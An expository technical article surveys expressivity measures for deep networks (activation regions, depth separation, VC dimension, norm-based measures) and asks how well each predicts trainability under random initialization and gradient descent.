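# Expressivity measures for deep neural networks and how they relate to trainability

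## Fully connected networks, expressivity and trainability

Expressivity is the range and complexity of the functions that a neural network architecture can compute. Trainability is how readily gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, reduces its training error within a fixed number of steps. Adding layers tends to increase expressivity but reduce trainability. As Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025) note in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, deeper networks are usually more expressive, but the gradients used to train them become unstable. Starting in 2016, theorists proposed several proxies for expressivity that can be computed on an untrained network. If such a proxy also predicted which networks will train, it would considerably reduce trial and error.

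### The network

A fully connected network, or multi-layer perceptron, consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before. The input x is a list of m numbers, for instance the pixel values of an image. Write h_0 = x. Each of the L hidden layers then computes

z_l = W_l h_{l−1} + b_l,  h_l = φ(z_l),  for l = 1, …, L,

and a last linear layer turns h_L into the output, f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}. The entries of the matrices W_l are the weights and those of the vectors b_l the biases. L is the depth, and n, the number of neurons in a hidden layer, is the width. Training changes the weights and biases and leaves the architecture (m, n, L and φ) alone. Symbols vary between papers: Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, write n for the depth and k for the width.

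The activation function φ acts on each number separately. Without it, the network would reduce to a single linear map. ReLU is max(0, t), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Hard tanh returns t unchanged between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range, while tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve between the same limits. The absolute value |t| is less common in practice but has properties that are useful for the theory. All of these functions except tanh are piecewise linear, so a network that uses them is also piecewise linear.

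We can work out the patches by hand for a small ReLU network with m = 2, n = 2, L = 2 and a single output. The first hidden layer has weight rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) with biases 0 and −1. The second has weight rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) with biases 1 and 0. The output is three times the first neuron of the second layer, minus the second neuron of that layer.

| Quantity | Input (2, 1) | Input (1, 2) |
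|---|---|---|
| z_1 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| h_1 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| z_2 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| h_2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Output | 2 | −2 |

All four neurons are on for the input (2, 1), and the network computes 3x₁ − 11x₂ + 7 wherever they are all on. For (1, 2), the first neuron of each layer is off, and the network computes 1 − x₁ − x₂. The activation pattern is the set of neurons that are on, and the change of pattern here makes the function much less steep.

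### Random starting weights

A network's initial weights cannot all be equal, because equal weights receive identical gradients and the network cannot learn (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026, *Optimal Initialization in Depth*). Practitioners therefore draw the weights at random. In the standard theoretical set-up, each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, and each bias from one with variance σ_b². (In the first layer, the number of inputs m replaces n.) Dividing by n compensates for each neuron adding up n terms, which leaves the weight scale σ_w as the quantity to choose.

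For ReLU there is a right choice, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived it in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Set the biases to zero. The variance of z_l is then n times the weight variance times the mean square of the incoming activations, which comes to σ_w² · E[h_{l−1}²]. Since z_{l−1} is symmetric around zero, ReLU removes half of its mean square, so E[h_{l−1}²] = ½ Var(z_{l−1}). Putting the two together gives

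Var(z_l) = (σ_w²/2) · Var(z_{l−1}).

With σ_w² = 1, thirty such steps shrink the variance by a factor of about a billion. With σ_w² = 2.2, a hundred steps increase it by a factor of about 14,000. Only σ_w² = 2 keeps it constant. With zero biases, this choice (weights of variance 2/n) is called He initialization. The original derivation was heuristic, and Nguyen (2021) gave a rigorous one in *A Fully Rigorous Proof of the Derivation of Xavier and He's Initialization*.

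He and colleagues tested their initialization rule on a 30-layer image classifier with 27 convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch, and 3 fully connected ones. The network trained with their rule but stalled with the older "Xavier" initialization, which uses variance 1/n. A 22-layer network trained with either, though it started to improve earlier with the new rule. The trained 30-layer network did worse than a 14-layer one, getting 38.56 percent of its first guesses wrong against 33.82 percent, so good initialization did not make the added depth useful.

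For fully connected ReLU networks, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that the mean squared length of the signal stays constant with depth when the weights have variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, and grows or decays exponentially at any other variance. They also trained networks of equal width and depth on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The initializations that preserved length were the ones that let training start quickly, and a suitably initialized network of depth 100 started training faster than one of depth 10. Two popular software libraries at the time drew weights from a normal distribution truncated at two standard deviations, which lowers the variance by less than a quarter, but this was enough to make the signal vanish in deep networks.

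However, a typical signal can shrink even when its mean square stays constant. Kogler and colleagues studied leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of zeroing them. At width 2 and slope 0.1, He initialization preserves the mean square exactly, yet the logarithm of the signal's length falls by about 0.82 per layer. Ten layers shrink a typical signal some 3,600 times, while rare, very large draws keep the mean square constant. The effect weakens as width grows. Hanin and Rolnick had earlier found that in ReLU networks, the variation in signal size from layer to layer grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, which is L/n when all widths are equal. Networks that mixed widths of 30 and 10 in different orders had the same sum as networks of constant width 15, and took about as long to start training at each depth. Networks of width 20 were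 faster at every depth. He initialization is therefore safe when the network is wide compared with its depth, but much less safe otherwise.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Gradient descent uses a loss, a number that measures the error on the training examples. At each step it replaces every parameter θ with θ − η · ∂loss/∂θ, where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent does the same but computes the loss on a random batch of examples at each step.

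By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the activations of layer l is a product with one pair of factors per remaining layer:

∂f/∂h_l = W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D_{l+1} W_{l+1}.

Each D_k is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of φ at layer k, which for ReLU are ones and zeros. In the small network above, the full product back to the input is (3, −11) at the first input, where every slope is one. At the second input, two slopes are zero and the product is (−1, −1).

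He and colleagues note that if each layer rescales the signal by a factor β, L layers rescale it by β^L, which rarely stays near 1 in a deep network. For ReLU, the backward calculation contains the same factor of one half as the forward one, because the slope is zero or one with equal probability, so σ_w² = 2 keeps the size of both the signal and the gradient stable. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, explains that without this stability, updates become too small to matter for some weights or too large to be precise for others. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, measured gradients in random networks of 240 layers and width 300. The gradient's size changed exponentially as it passed back through the layers, over many orders of magnitude, vanishing at small weight scales and exploding at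 large ones.

The absolute value avoids part of this because its slope is always 1 or −1, so it never zeroes out a gradient. Massucco and colleagues showed that a layer combining it with an orthogonal weight matrix (one that preserves lengths) exactly preserves the size of gradients passing back through it, which a ReLU layer cannot do. In their MNIST tests, with width 64 and between 5 and 200 layers, plain ReLU networks trained reliably at all depths when every layer started from the same orthogonal matrix, but not when each layer started from its own randomly drawn orthogonal matrix or from He initialization.

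### Three senses of expressivity

"The functions a network can compute" can refer to any of three sets, which Hanin and Rolnick (2019) distinguish in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. For a given architecture, F_express contains every function that some choice of weights produces. F_init is the much smaller set where randomly initialized networks concentrate. F_learn lies between them and contains the functions that gradient descent has a non-vanishing probability of reaching.

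They offer these as intuition, not as formal definitions. F_init can't strictly exclude any function in F_express, because a normal distribution gives some density to every setting of the weights. It describes where the draws typically fall. F_learn is even less precise, because it depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture. Hanin and Rolnick trained a small network to memorize random labels for 5,000 points in the plane. With the architecture, and therefore F_express, unchanged, learning worked at a learning rate of 0.001 but failed at 0.01, and a badly scaled initialization kept accuracy low.

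A theorem about one of these sets may imply little about the others. Many classical results concern F_express. They show that some deep network computes a function that a shallow one could match only at enormous size. Raghu and colleagues object that such results often assume unrealistic shapes, such as exponentially large widths, and often depend on one specific function. They therefore start from random weights, which also provide a baseline for judging what training changes. This approach measures F_init, and whether the results carry over to F_learn is an empirical question. Hanin and Rolnick found that for one measure, the number of activation regions, F_init and F_learn are close together and both fall far short of F_express. They suggest that depth may be useful more for its effect on optimization than for the functions it adds.

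### What counts as trainable

*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states that a network's expressivity "does not ensure its trainability". Theory can sometimes guarantee trainability, but the guarantees have required networks far larger than those used in practice. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, earlier theorems required at least 50,000⁸ parameters, while a standard image classifier that trains well on such data has about 11 million. The paper lowers the requirement to roughly the number of training examples. The evidence on expressivity measures, however, comes mostly from experiments, which define trainability by whatever the experimenters recorded.

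Schoenholz and colleagues recorded training accuracy after a fixed number of steps, 200 in one MNIST experiment and 2,000 on CIFAR-10. They chose learning rates by searching over powers of ten, and used a lower rate for networks deeper than about 200 layers. Zhang and Yu (2021), in *Variability of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran 40,000 steps of gradient descent at each of ten learning rates and kept the best training result. Hanin and Rolnick counted the passes through the data that a network needed to reach 20 percent test accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives about 10 percent, so their count measures whether learning starts at all. They held the learning rate at 0.01 for every depth, and they point out that a rate that changed with depth could have made up for some of the bad initializations. A network that fails at one learning rate may need another, so the best result over several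 rates is a fairer test of trainability.

Trainability in this sense concerns the training examples, while generalization is performance on new data. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) treats trainability, generalization and expressivity as three distinct properties. The networks that Schoenholz and colleagues trained could reach 100 percent training accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their test accuracy was 98 percent on MNIST and only 55 percent on CIFAR-10. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, identified large ranges of settings in which very wide, deep networks memorize the training set but fail completely on new data.

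### Why a link is plausible

Suppose a network's random weights give every input the same output c, and two training examples have the labels 0 and 1. The squared error is c² + (1 − c)², which is at least ½ for any c. To reduce it further, training must make the two outputs differ, which is difficult. The last hidden layer is nearly identical for both inputs, so changing the output weights changes both outputs by nearly the same amount. Changing an earlier weight slightly alters the signal at that layer, but Schoenholz and colleagues argue that if the later layers map the original and altered signals to the same point, the derivative with respect to that weight is close to zero. The architecture may have many weight settings that separate the examples, but gradient descent gets almost no information about where they are.

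Too much sensitivity causes the opposite problem. If later layers drive nearby signals far apart, the derivative is huge and describes the loss only very close to the current weights. The slopes of the small network above changed from (3, −11) to (−1, −1) between two inputs, and in a very sensitive network such changes occur over very short distances. Similar training examples then produce unrelated gradients, so a step that helps with one example doesn't reliably help with the next.

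The argument against merging inputs is stronger than the argument against scattering them, because a merged input can't be told apart from the others, whereas a small enough learning rate can compensate for large gradients. For extremely wide networks, Xiao and colleagues found that "chaotic" networks, which scatter their inputs, can become easier to train as they get deeper if the learning rate falls exponentially with depth, but that they stop generalizing. So a measure of expressivity at random weights probably predicts failure when it is close to zero. A high value is harder to interpret, because the outcome then depends on the learning rate and on whether the experimenters measured training error or test error.

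## What surveys of expressivity measure

Most surveys of expressivity deal with F_express, the functions that an architecture can compute with the best possible weights. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) reviews how closely networks of a given size can approximate various classes of functions. *Expressivity of deep neural networks* (Li and Kutyniok, 2025) covers similar material for ReLU networks and adds transformers. *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) is broader and includes the complexity of trained networks. Unlike these surveys, the short one by Raghu and colleagues summarizes a single paper of their own and starts from random weights.

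### Capacity and effective complexity

"Complexity" can describe an architecture or a single function, and Hu and colleagues give the two senses separate names. Effective complexity is how complicated the network's function is at one particular setting of the weights. Expressive capacity is the upper limit over all settings:

capacity(H) = sup { complexity(h) : h in H },

where H is the set of functions that the architecture can compute and sup is the least upper bound. Their example is the formula ax² + bx + c. Its capacity is quadratic, but with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 it gives only the straight line x + 1. Trained networks, they note, may likewise be much simpler than their architecture allows.

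Adding layers to a network cannot reduce its capacity. The added layers can copy their input, so the deeper network can compute everything the shallower one can. (A ReLU layer can copy its input exactly because the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer are never negative.) Trainability, however, can fall with depth. Gühring and colleagues recount how the designers of residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, saw accuracy drop in ordinary networks beyond a certain depth, even on the training data. Overfitting would have lowered accuracy only on new data, so the designers concluded that good weights existed but the optimizer was failing to find them.

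Gühring and colleagues split a network's total error into three parts. The approximation error is the gap between the target and the best function in the hypothesis class H. The estimation error comes from having only a finite sample of data. The training error, as they use the term, is the gap between the best possible fit to that sample and the fit the optimizer finds. Trainability concerns only the training error, and their survey bounds only the approximation error. Li and Kutyniok use a similar split, with a term for "optimization error", but they too concentrate on approximation.

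### Universal approximation

The best-known result about F_express is the universal approximation theorem. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous target function on a closed, bounded set of inputs and any error ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer comes within ε of the target everywhere on the set.

For a smooth activation function and a single input x, the proof is short. The expression

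[φ((w + h)x + b) − φ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two hidden neurons. As h shrinks, it approaches x · φ′(wx + b), and setting w = 0 leaves x times a constant. Higher derivatives give x², x³ and so on in the same way. Networks can therefore imitate any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function. A polynomial activation function fails because a network with one hidden layer then produces only polynomials of limited degree.

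Depth can replace width in the universal approximation theorem. ReLU networks m + 1 neurons wide can approximate any continuous function on the m-dimensional unit cube if they are deep enough, but networks of width m cannot, whatever their depth. The theorem does not limit the network's size, however, and for the usual activation functions no single size is enough for every continuous target.

The proof also shows that good weights can look strange. With h = 0.001, the two neurons have almost identical incoming weights, their outgoing weights are 1,000 and −1,000, and the useful signal is the tiny difference between their outputs. Random initialization doesn't produce weights like these, and the theorem gives no reason to expect gradient descent to reach them.

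### Depth separation and the sawtooth

Depth separation results identify functions that a deep network computes cheaply and a shallow one only at great expense. The standard example, from the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky, uses a tent function T, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On that interval, two ReLU neurons are enough:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

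Feeding the tent into itself gives a function with four pieces:

- T(T(x)) = 4x for x from 0 to ¼
- T(T(x)) = 2 − 4x from ¼ to ½
- T(T(x)) = 4x − 2 from ½ to ¾
- T(T(x)) = 4 − 4x from ¾ to 1

The first tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second goes through its full shape twice. Composing three tents gives four teeth with slopes of 8 and −8. Composing k tents gives 2^k linear pieces and takes k hidden layers of two neurons each. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one kink, so the same function needs at least 2^k − 1 neurons.

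| Compositions | Linear pieces | Neurons, deep network | Neurons, one hidden layer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |

The deep network is no smaller at two compositions, but at ten it is about fifty times smaller. This is because adding two piecewise linear functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, whereas composing them can multiply those numbers. Li and Kutyniok use this to show that a ReLU network with one input, L hidden layers and width n has at most (2n)^L pieces. Telgarsky's general theorem, as Gühring and colleagues give it, covers many other activation functions. For every k, networks with about k³ layers and k³ neurons can compute exactly some functions that networks with about k layers and 2^k neurons cannot approximate arbitrarily well.

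A sawtooth is a rather artificial target, and its weights are set by hand. (Hanin and Rolnick's trained networks had far fewer pieces than such constructions allow.) The case for depth also rests on smoother functions. Li and Kutyniok show that for every twice continuously differentiable function that is not linear, a ReLU network's error is at least c·(2n)^(−2L), where c depends on the function. This is because a network with few pieces must have at least one long piece, and a curved function departs from a straight line by an amount that grows with the square of the length. To reach error ε for any such function, a network with one hidden layer therefore needs on the order of ε^(−1/2) neurons. For a network of fixed width, the bound requires only about log(1/ε) neurons, which is enough for some functions.

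### Approximation rates

One such function is x², and the sawtooth is what makes it cheap. For x between 0 and 1,

x² = x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

At x = ¼, the first two terms give ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛, and the third subtracts 1/16, giving the exact answer, 1/16. Each further term divides the worst error by four, so the depth needed for error ε grows only as log(1/ε). The same construction approximates products through the identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), and polynomials can be built from those products.

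Dmitry Yarotsky extended this to general smooth functions by dividing the input space into small patches and using a polynomial on each. If the target's derivatives up to order r are all at most 1 in absolute value on the m-dimensional unit cube, a ReLU network can reach error ε with on the order of ε^(−m/r) · log(1/ε) weights and log(1/ε) layers.

The required number of weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs m, a difficulty known as the curse of dimensionality. If r = 2 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constants and the logarithm, two inputs require 100 weights, ten inputs require 10 billion, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit require 10^784. Small networks still learn MNIST, so recognizing digits must be far easier than approximating the hardest functions in the class.

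Networks need fewer weights when the target function is assumed to have more structure. Gühring and colleagues describe a function of eight inputs that combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that each step has only two inputs. With a suitable smooth activation function, a deep network that mirrors this tree needs on the order of 7·ε^(−2/r) weights, while a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−8/r). At the same r and ε, that is roughly 700 weights compared with 100 million.

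One of the lower bounds also applies to training. If the weights must depend continuously on the target function, any method needs at least on the order of ε^(−m/r) of them, however deep the network. Very deep ReLU networks can reduce the exponent from m/r to as little as m/(2r), but only if the weights can jump when the target changes slightly. Gradient descent with a smooth activation function, a fixed starting point and a fixed number of steps is a continuous procedure, so it cannot achieve the faster rates, even though weights that achieve them exist.

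### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension comes from classification theory and counts labelings instead of measuring error. It is the largest N for which the architecture can label some set of N inputs with zeros and ones in all 2^N ways by varying its weights. For example, a straight line in the plane has VC dimension 3 because it can divide three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but cannot divide any set of four points in all sixteen.

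Gühring and colleagues use an upper bound of order M² on the VC dimension of ReLU networks with M weights. In 2019, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian published nearly tight bounds that also account for depth. With L layers, the VC dimension is at most of order M·L·log M, and some networks reach order M·L·log(M/L). So for a fixed number of weights, a deeper network can fit arbitrary labels on more points.

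The VC dimension also explains the exponent m/(2r) above. A network that can approximate every function in Yarotsky's class can also produce every labeling of a grid of about ε^(−m/r) points, so its VC dimension must be at least that large. Since the VC dimension is at most of order M², M must be at least of order ε^(−m/(2r)).

The measure is an incomplete guide to training because it counts every labeling that some choice of weights produces, whether or not an optimizer could find those weights.

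### Norm-based measures

Approximation rates and VC bounds count neurons or weights and ignore how large the weights are. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) argue that such counts reveal little about modern networks, which often have many more weights than training examples. They instead limit the size of the weights and leave the width unlimited.

Their construction goes layer by layer. Let B_0 contain the linear functions w·x + b with bounded w and b. For ReLU, B_L then contains all sums

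v_1·ReLU(f_1) + v_2·ReLU(f_2) + …, with each f_k in B_{L−1} and |v_1| + |v_2| + … ≤ 1,

together with the limits of such sums. (Nakhleh and Nowak number these classes one higher, because they count the output layer.) The norm of a function is the smallest factor by which one must scale up B_L to include it. For a given network, the "path norm" provides an upper bound: multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output, then add up the products.

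By this measure, depth adds almost nothing when there is a single input between −1 and 1. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that every function in B_L, however large L is, equals a function in B_1 multiplied by at most 2. The sawtooth is consistent with this result because its norm is very large. After k compositions, its slope changes by 2^(k+1) at each of 2^k − 1 kinks, and its norm at any depth is at least half the total, or (2^k − 1)·2^k. For the 20-neuron network with ten compositions, that is more than a million. The sawtooth's teeth depend as much on amplification from layer to layer as on the nonlinearity. If the tent is only half as high, its output never exceeds ½, and the next tent is a straight line up to that point, so further compositions never add a second tooth.

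With several inputs, the same limit applies along any line through the center of the input space, which rules out rapid oscillation at every depth. A second hidden layer still allows additional functions. For example, a pyramid, which falls linearly from its peak until it reaches zero, has a finite norm with two hidden layers but an infinite norm with one. It is not known whether a third hidden layer adds any more functions.

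Hertrich and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that representing every continuous piecewise linear function of m inputs exactly requires ⌈log₂(m + 1)⌉ hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Bakaev and colleagues disproved this in 2026 by showing that ⌈log₃(m − 1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers are enough. For four inputs, two hidden layers are enough, rather than the conjectured three.

Whether depth gives an advantage depends on the choice of weight norm. Weight decay, a common training penalty, uses the sum of squared weights. Doubling every weight in a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no biases multiplies its output by 2^(L+1), but raises this sum only fourfold. A deep network can therefore amplify its output greatly with a comparatively small increase in the sum, and several of the classical advantages of depth remain under this norm.

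Nakhleh and Nowak address training more directly than the approximation surveys do. They prove that some network of finite width minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on the norm. But this result, too, is about the best weights, and it does not show whether gradient descent finds them.

### Best weights or random weights

Raghu and colleagues turned to random networks partly because many existing results concern one specific function. That objection is now somewhat weaker, since approximation rates cover whole classes of functions and Li and Kutyniok's lower bound covers every smooth curved function. A more serious problem for trainability is that the constructions use weights set by hand, sometimes with great precision, whereas training starts from random weights.

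Raghu and colleagues survey three measures of expressivity. The first is the number of activation patterns. The second is the number of transitions, in which a neuron switches from one linear piece to another as the input moves. The third is the number of dichotomies, meaning the different labelings that a fixed set of inputs receives across weight settings. This measure is the closest of the three to the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which every labeling is possible. All three measures grow exponentially with depth in their random networks, and Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the growth of trajectory length.

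Worst-case results are also useful. A lower bound that holds for all weights also holds for the weights that training finds, so if no setting comes within ε of the target, no initialization or learning rate will help. Measurements on random networks cannot rule out a target in this way, because a network that starts with a simple function may learn a complicated one. Worst-case results also do not depend on σ_w or the learning rate, so they are suitable for comparing architectures, which Li and Kutyniok see as one of the main uses of approximation theory.

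Measures of capacity do not depend on a network's starting weights, so they cannot explain most failures of training. The 30-layer classifier of He and colleagues trained with one initialization and stalled with another. Any measure of capacity would have had the same value for both runs, because only the initialization differed. A measure that depends on the starting weights could at least have distinguished them.

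## Activation patterns and the largest number a network can have

A network's activation patterns depend on its weights as well as its architecture. We can count the patterns of any particular network, trained or untrained, and the largest count over all settings of the weights is a measure of the architecture's capacity. Random and trained networks usually have far fewer patterns than this maximum.

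### Patterns, regions and transitions

*On the expressive power of deep neural networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), the full paper behind their survey, gives the basic definitions. A transition occurs when a neuron switches between the linear pieces of its activation function. ReLU has two pieces and hard tanh has three. The activation pattern lists the current piece of every hidden neuron, so a ReLU network with nL hidden neurons has at most 2^(nL) patterns, and a hard tanh network has at most 3^(nL). An activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern.

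A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes a single linear function. It can contain several activation regions, because neighboring activation patterns can produce the same function. Hanin and Rolnick note that this can happen when a whole layer is off. In the earlier ReLU network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons, changing both second-layer biases to −1 leaves the second layer completely off near the input (½, ½), so the output there is 0. Both first-layer neurons switch at this input, so four activation regions with different first-layer patterns meet there, and all four belong to the same linear region. For almost all weights, however, most activation regions have different linear functions, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually close.

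In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, no two of which are equivalent. Some include activation regions that are only a line or a point, some require regions to be convex, and some let a region consist of separate parts. Their example network with two inputs and six hidden neurons has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition. These differences have led to small errors in published proofs, but they hardly matter for the bounds below, which grow exponentially under any of the definitions.

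### How the layers cut up the input space

A ReLU neuron in the first layer switches where w·x + b = 0. These points form a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and in general a hyperplane, a flat surface with one fewer dimension than the input space. A hard tanh neuron switches at two parallel hyperplanes, where w·x + b equals −1 and 1. In the small network, the first layer's lines are x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cut the plane into four regions.

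Within each of these regions, the first layer's output is a linear function of the input, so a second-layer neuron also switches along a straight line. But the linear function differs between regions, so the line bends at the border. With the original biases, the first neuron of the second layer switches along x₁ + x₂ = 2 where x₁ < x₂, and along x₂ = (x₁ + 2)/3 where x₁ > x₂. The two lines meet at (1, 1), on the border between the regions.

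The second layer cuts the region where both first-layer neurons are on into three pieces, and the region where only the second is on into two. It leaves the other two regions whole, for a total of seven. Where both first-layer neurons are off, the second layer receives (0, 0) for every input, so it cannot cut that region. A third layer would cut the resulting regions along its own lines, and so on for deeper layers.

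Because of the bends, a neuron in a later layer can switch several times along a straight path, whereas a first-layer ReLU neuron can switch only once. If we hold x₂ at 2 and increase x₁, the first neuron of the second layer is on until x₁ = 0, off until x₁ = 4, and then on again.

Once a straight path leaves an activation region, the network's activation pattern there never recurs along that path, because every activation region is convex. For a fixed pattern, each neuron's pre-activation z is a linear function of the input, and the pattern determines only whether z must be positive. Each requirement confines the input to one side of a hyperplane, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces. Such an intersection contains the entire straight segment between any two of its points, so a straight path that leaves the region cannot return. The same argument works for any piecewise linear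 activation function. Linear regions, however, need not be convex.

### An upper bound on the number of regions

Let r(k, m) be the largest number of regions that k hyperplanes can make in m dimensions. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) sketches a proof for lines in a plane. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so they divide it into at most k + 1 segments, each of which splits one region in two. An empty plane is one region, so r(k, 2) is 2, 4, 7 and 11 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

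In m dimensions, the new hyperplane is itself a space of m − 1 dimensions, and the k − 1 existing hyperplanes cut it into at most r(k−1, m−1) pieces. Each piece splits one region, so

r(k, m) = r(k−1, m) + r(k−1, m−1),

and the solution is

r(k, m) = C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, m),

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects out of k. If k is at most m, the sum is 2^k. If k is much larger than m, it is roughly k^m/m!.

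Hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in "general position", which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three pass through one point. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) notes that randomly generated hyperplanes almost surely satisfy this condition. For a network with one hidden layer, almost every setting of the weights and biases therefore gives the same number of activation regions, whatever the value of σ_w. (Zero biases are an exception, because all the lines then pass through the origin, and four of them make only 8 regions instead of 11.) So for one hidden layer, the count cannot be used to tell a good weight scale from a bad one.

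Each new layer can cut every existing region into at most r(n, m) pieces, so a ReLU network with L layers has at most r(n, m)^L activation regions. Raghu and colleagues write this bound as O(n^(mL)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times n^(mL) as the width n increases. A hard tanh layer has two hyperplanes per neuron, so the bound for a hard tanh network is O((2n)^(mL)). Both bounds have the number of layers in the exponent and the width only in the base.

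Raghu and colleagues use a network with two inputs and three layers of four neurons to illustrate how layers cut the input space into regions. The first layer makes at most r(4, 2) = 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 regions, the first two layers at most 121, and all three at most 1,331. A single layer of twelve neurons makes at most 1 + 12 + 66 = 79. This comparison does not yet prove that depth helps, because networks can reach 79 regions with a single layer, while 1,331 is only an upper bound.

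### Constructions with many regions

To prove that depth helps, Pascanu and colleagues constructed deep networks with more regions than any shallow network of the same size. Their most efficient construction uses two ReLU neurons per input to compute an absolute value:

|x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁).

With two inputs, four neurons can compute |x₁| and |x₂|. This folds the plane along both axes, so that the four quadrants lie on top of each other. Any cut that the next layer makes in the folded plane appears in all four quadrants. If the second layer shifts the folded plane and folds it again, 16 parts of the original plane lie on top of each other. The third layer's four lines cut each part into 11 pieces, giving 16 × 11 = 176 regions, more than twice the 79 that a single layer of 12 neurons can reach.

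Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to wider layers. They assign ⌊n/m⌋ neurons to each input coordinate, where the brackets mean rounding down, and add the neurons' outputs with alternating signs. The result is a zigzag, similar to the sawtooth, that folds the coordinate ⌊n/m⌋ times. The maximum number of regions is therefore at least

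⌊n/m⌋^(m(L−1)) · r(n, m).

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this grows at the same rate as Raghu and colleagues' upper bound. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) folded each coordinate one extra time, which replaces ⌊n/m⌋ with ⌊n/m⌋ + 1 if the width is at least 3m. The table gives the resulting numbers for networks with two inputs.

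| Regions | Three layers of 4 | Three layers of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum for one layer with as many neurons | 79 | 172 |
| At least (Pascanu and colleagues) | 176 | 198 |
| At least (Montúfar and colleagues) | 176 | 1,782 |
| At least (Serra and colleagues) | does not apply | 5,632 |
| At most (Raghu and colleagues) | 1,331 | 10,648 |

The constructions use hand-picked weights, but the weights do not have to be exact. Montúfar and colleagues point out that every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights preserves all the regions. Randomly drawn weights therefore have a positive, though possibly tiny, probability of producing at least as many regions.

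A high count also overstates a network's flexibility. The network with 176 regions has 57 weights and biases, but 176 independent linear functions of two inputs would require 528 numbers. Most of its regions are folded copies of one another. Pascanu and colleagues treat the number of regions as an upper bound on flexibility and see the dependence between regions as an advantage, because a network with so many independent pieces would grossly overfit its training data.

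### Sharper upper bounds

Raghu and colleagues' upper bound assumes that every region can be cut into r(n, m) pieces. Serra and colleagues improved on it by taking into account how many neurons are on. If only j neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output varies in at most j dimensions, and later layers cannot restore the lost dimensions. In the small network with two layers of two neurons, the first layer's four regions have 2, 1, 1 and 0 neurons on. The second layer can cut them into at most 4, 3, 3 and 1 pieces, so the total is at most 11 instead of 4² = 16. (The actual number was seven.)

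In general, for layers of equal width, the bound is the sum of

C(n, j_1) · C(n, j_2) ⋯ C(n, j_L)

over all whole numbers j_1, …, j_L from 0 up to certain limits. The limit for j_l is the smallest of m, n − j_1, …, n − j_(l−1). For two inputs and three layers of three neurons, this lowers the maximum from 343 to 208. With a single input and at least three neurons per layer, the bound is (n + 1)^L, and Serra and colleagues constructed networks that reach it exactly.

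For three layers of four neurons, their formula still gives 1,331 regions, but no network can have that many. Suppose the first layer makes all 11 of its regions. Far from the origin, the first-layer neurons that are on in one direction are off in the opposite direction, so the numbers of active neurons in the two directions add up to four. Around a large circle, the neurons switch one at a time, so the number cannot be two everywhere. Some region therefore has at most one neuron on, and the second layer can cut that region into at most five pieces instead of 11. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) obtains tighter bounds by tracking, layer by layer, how many regions have an output of each dimension, though the result is a procedure instead of a closed formula. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes other refinements, including bounds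 that use a network's actual weights and one that accounts for missing connections.

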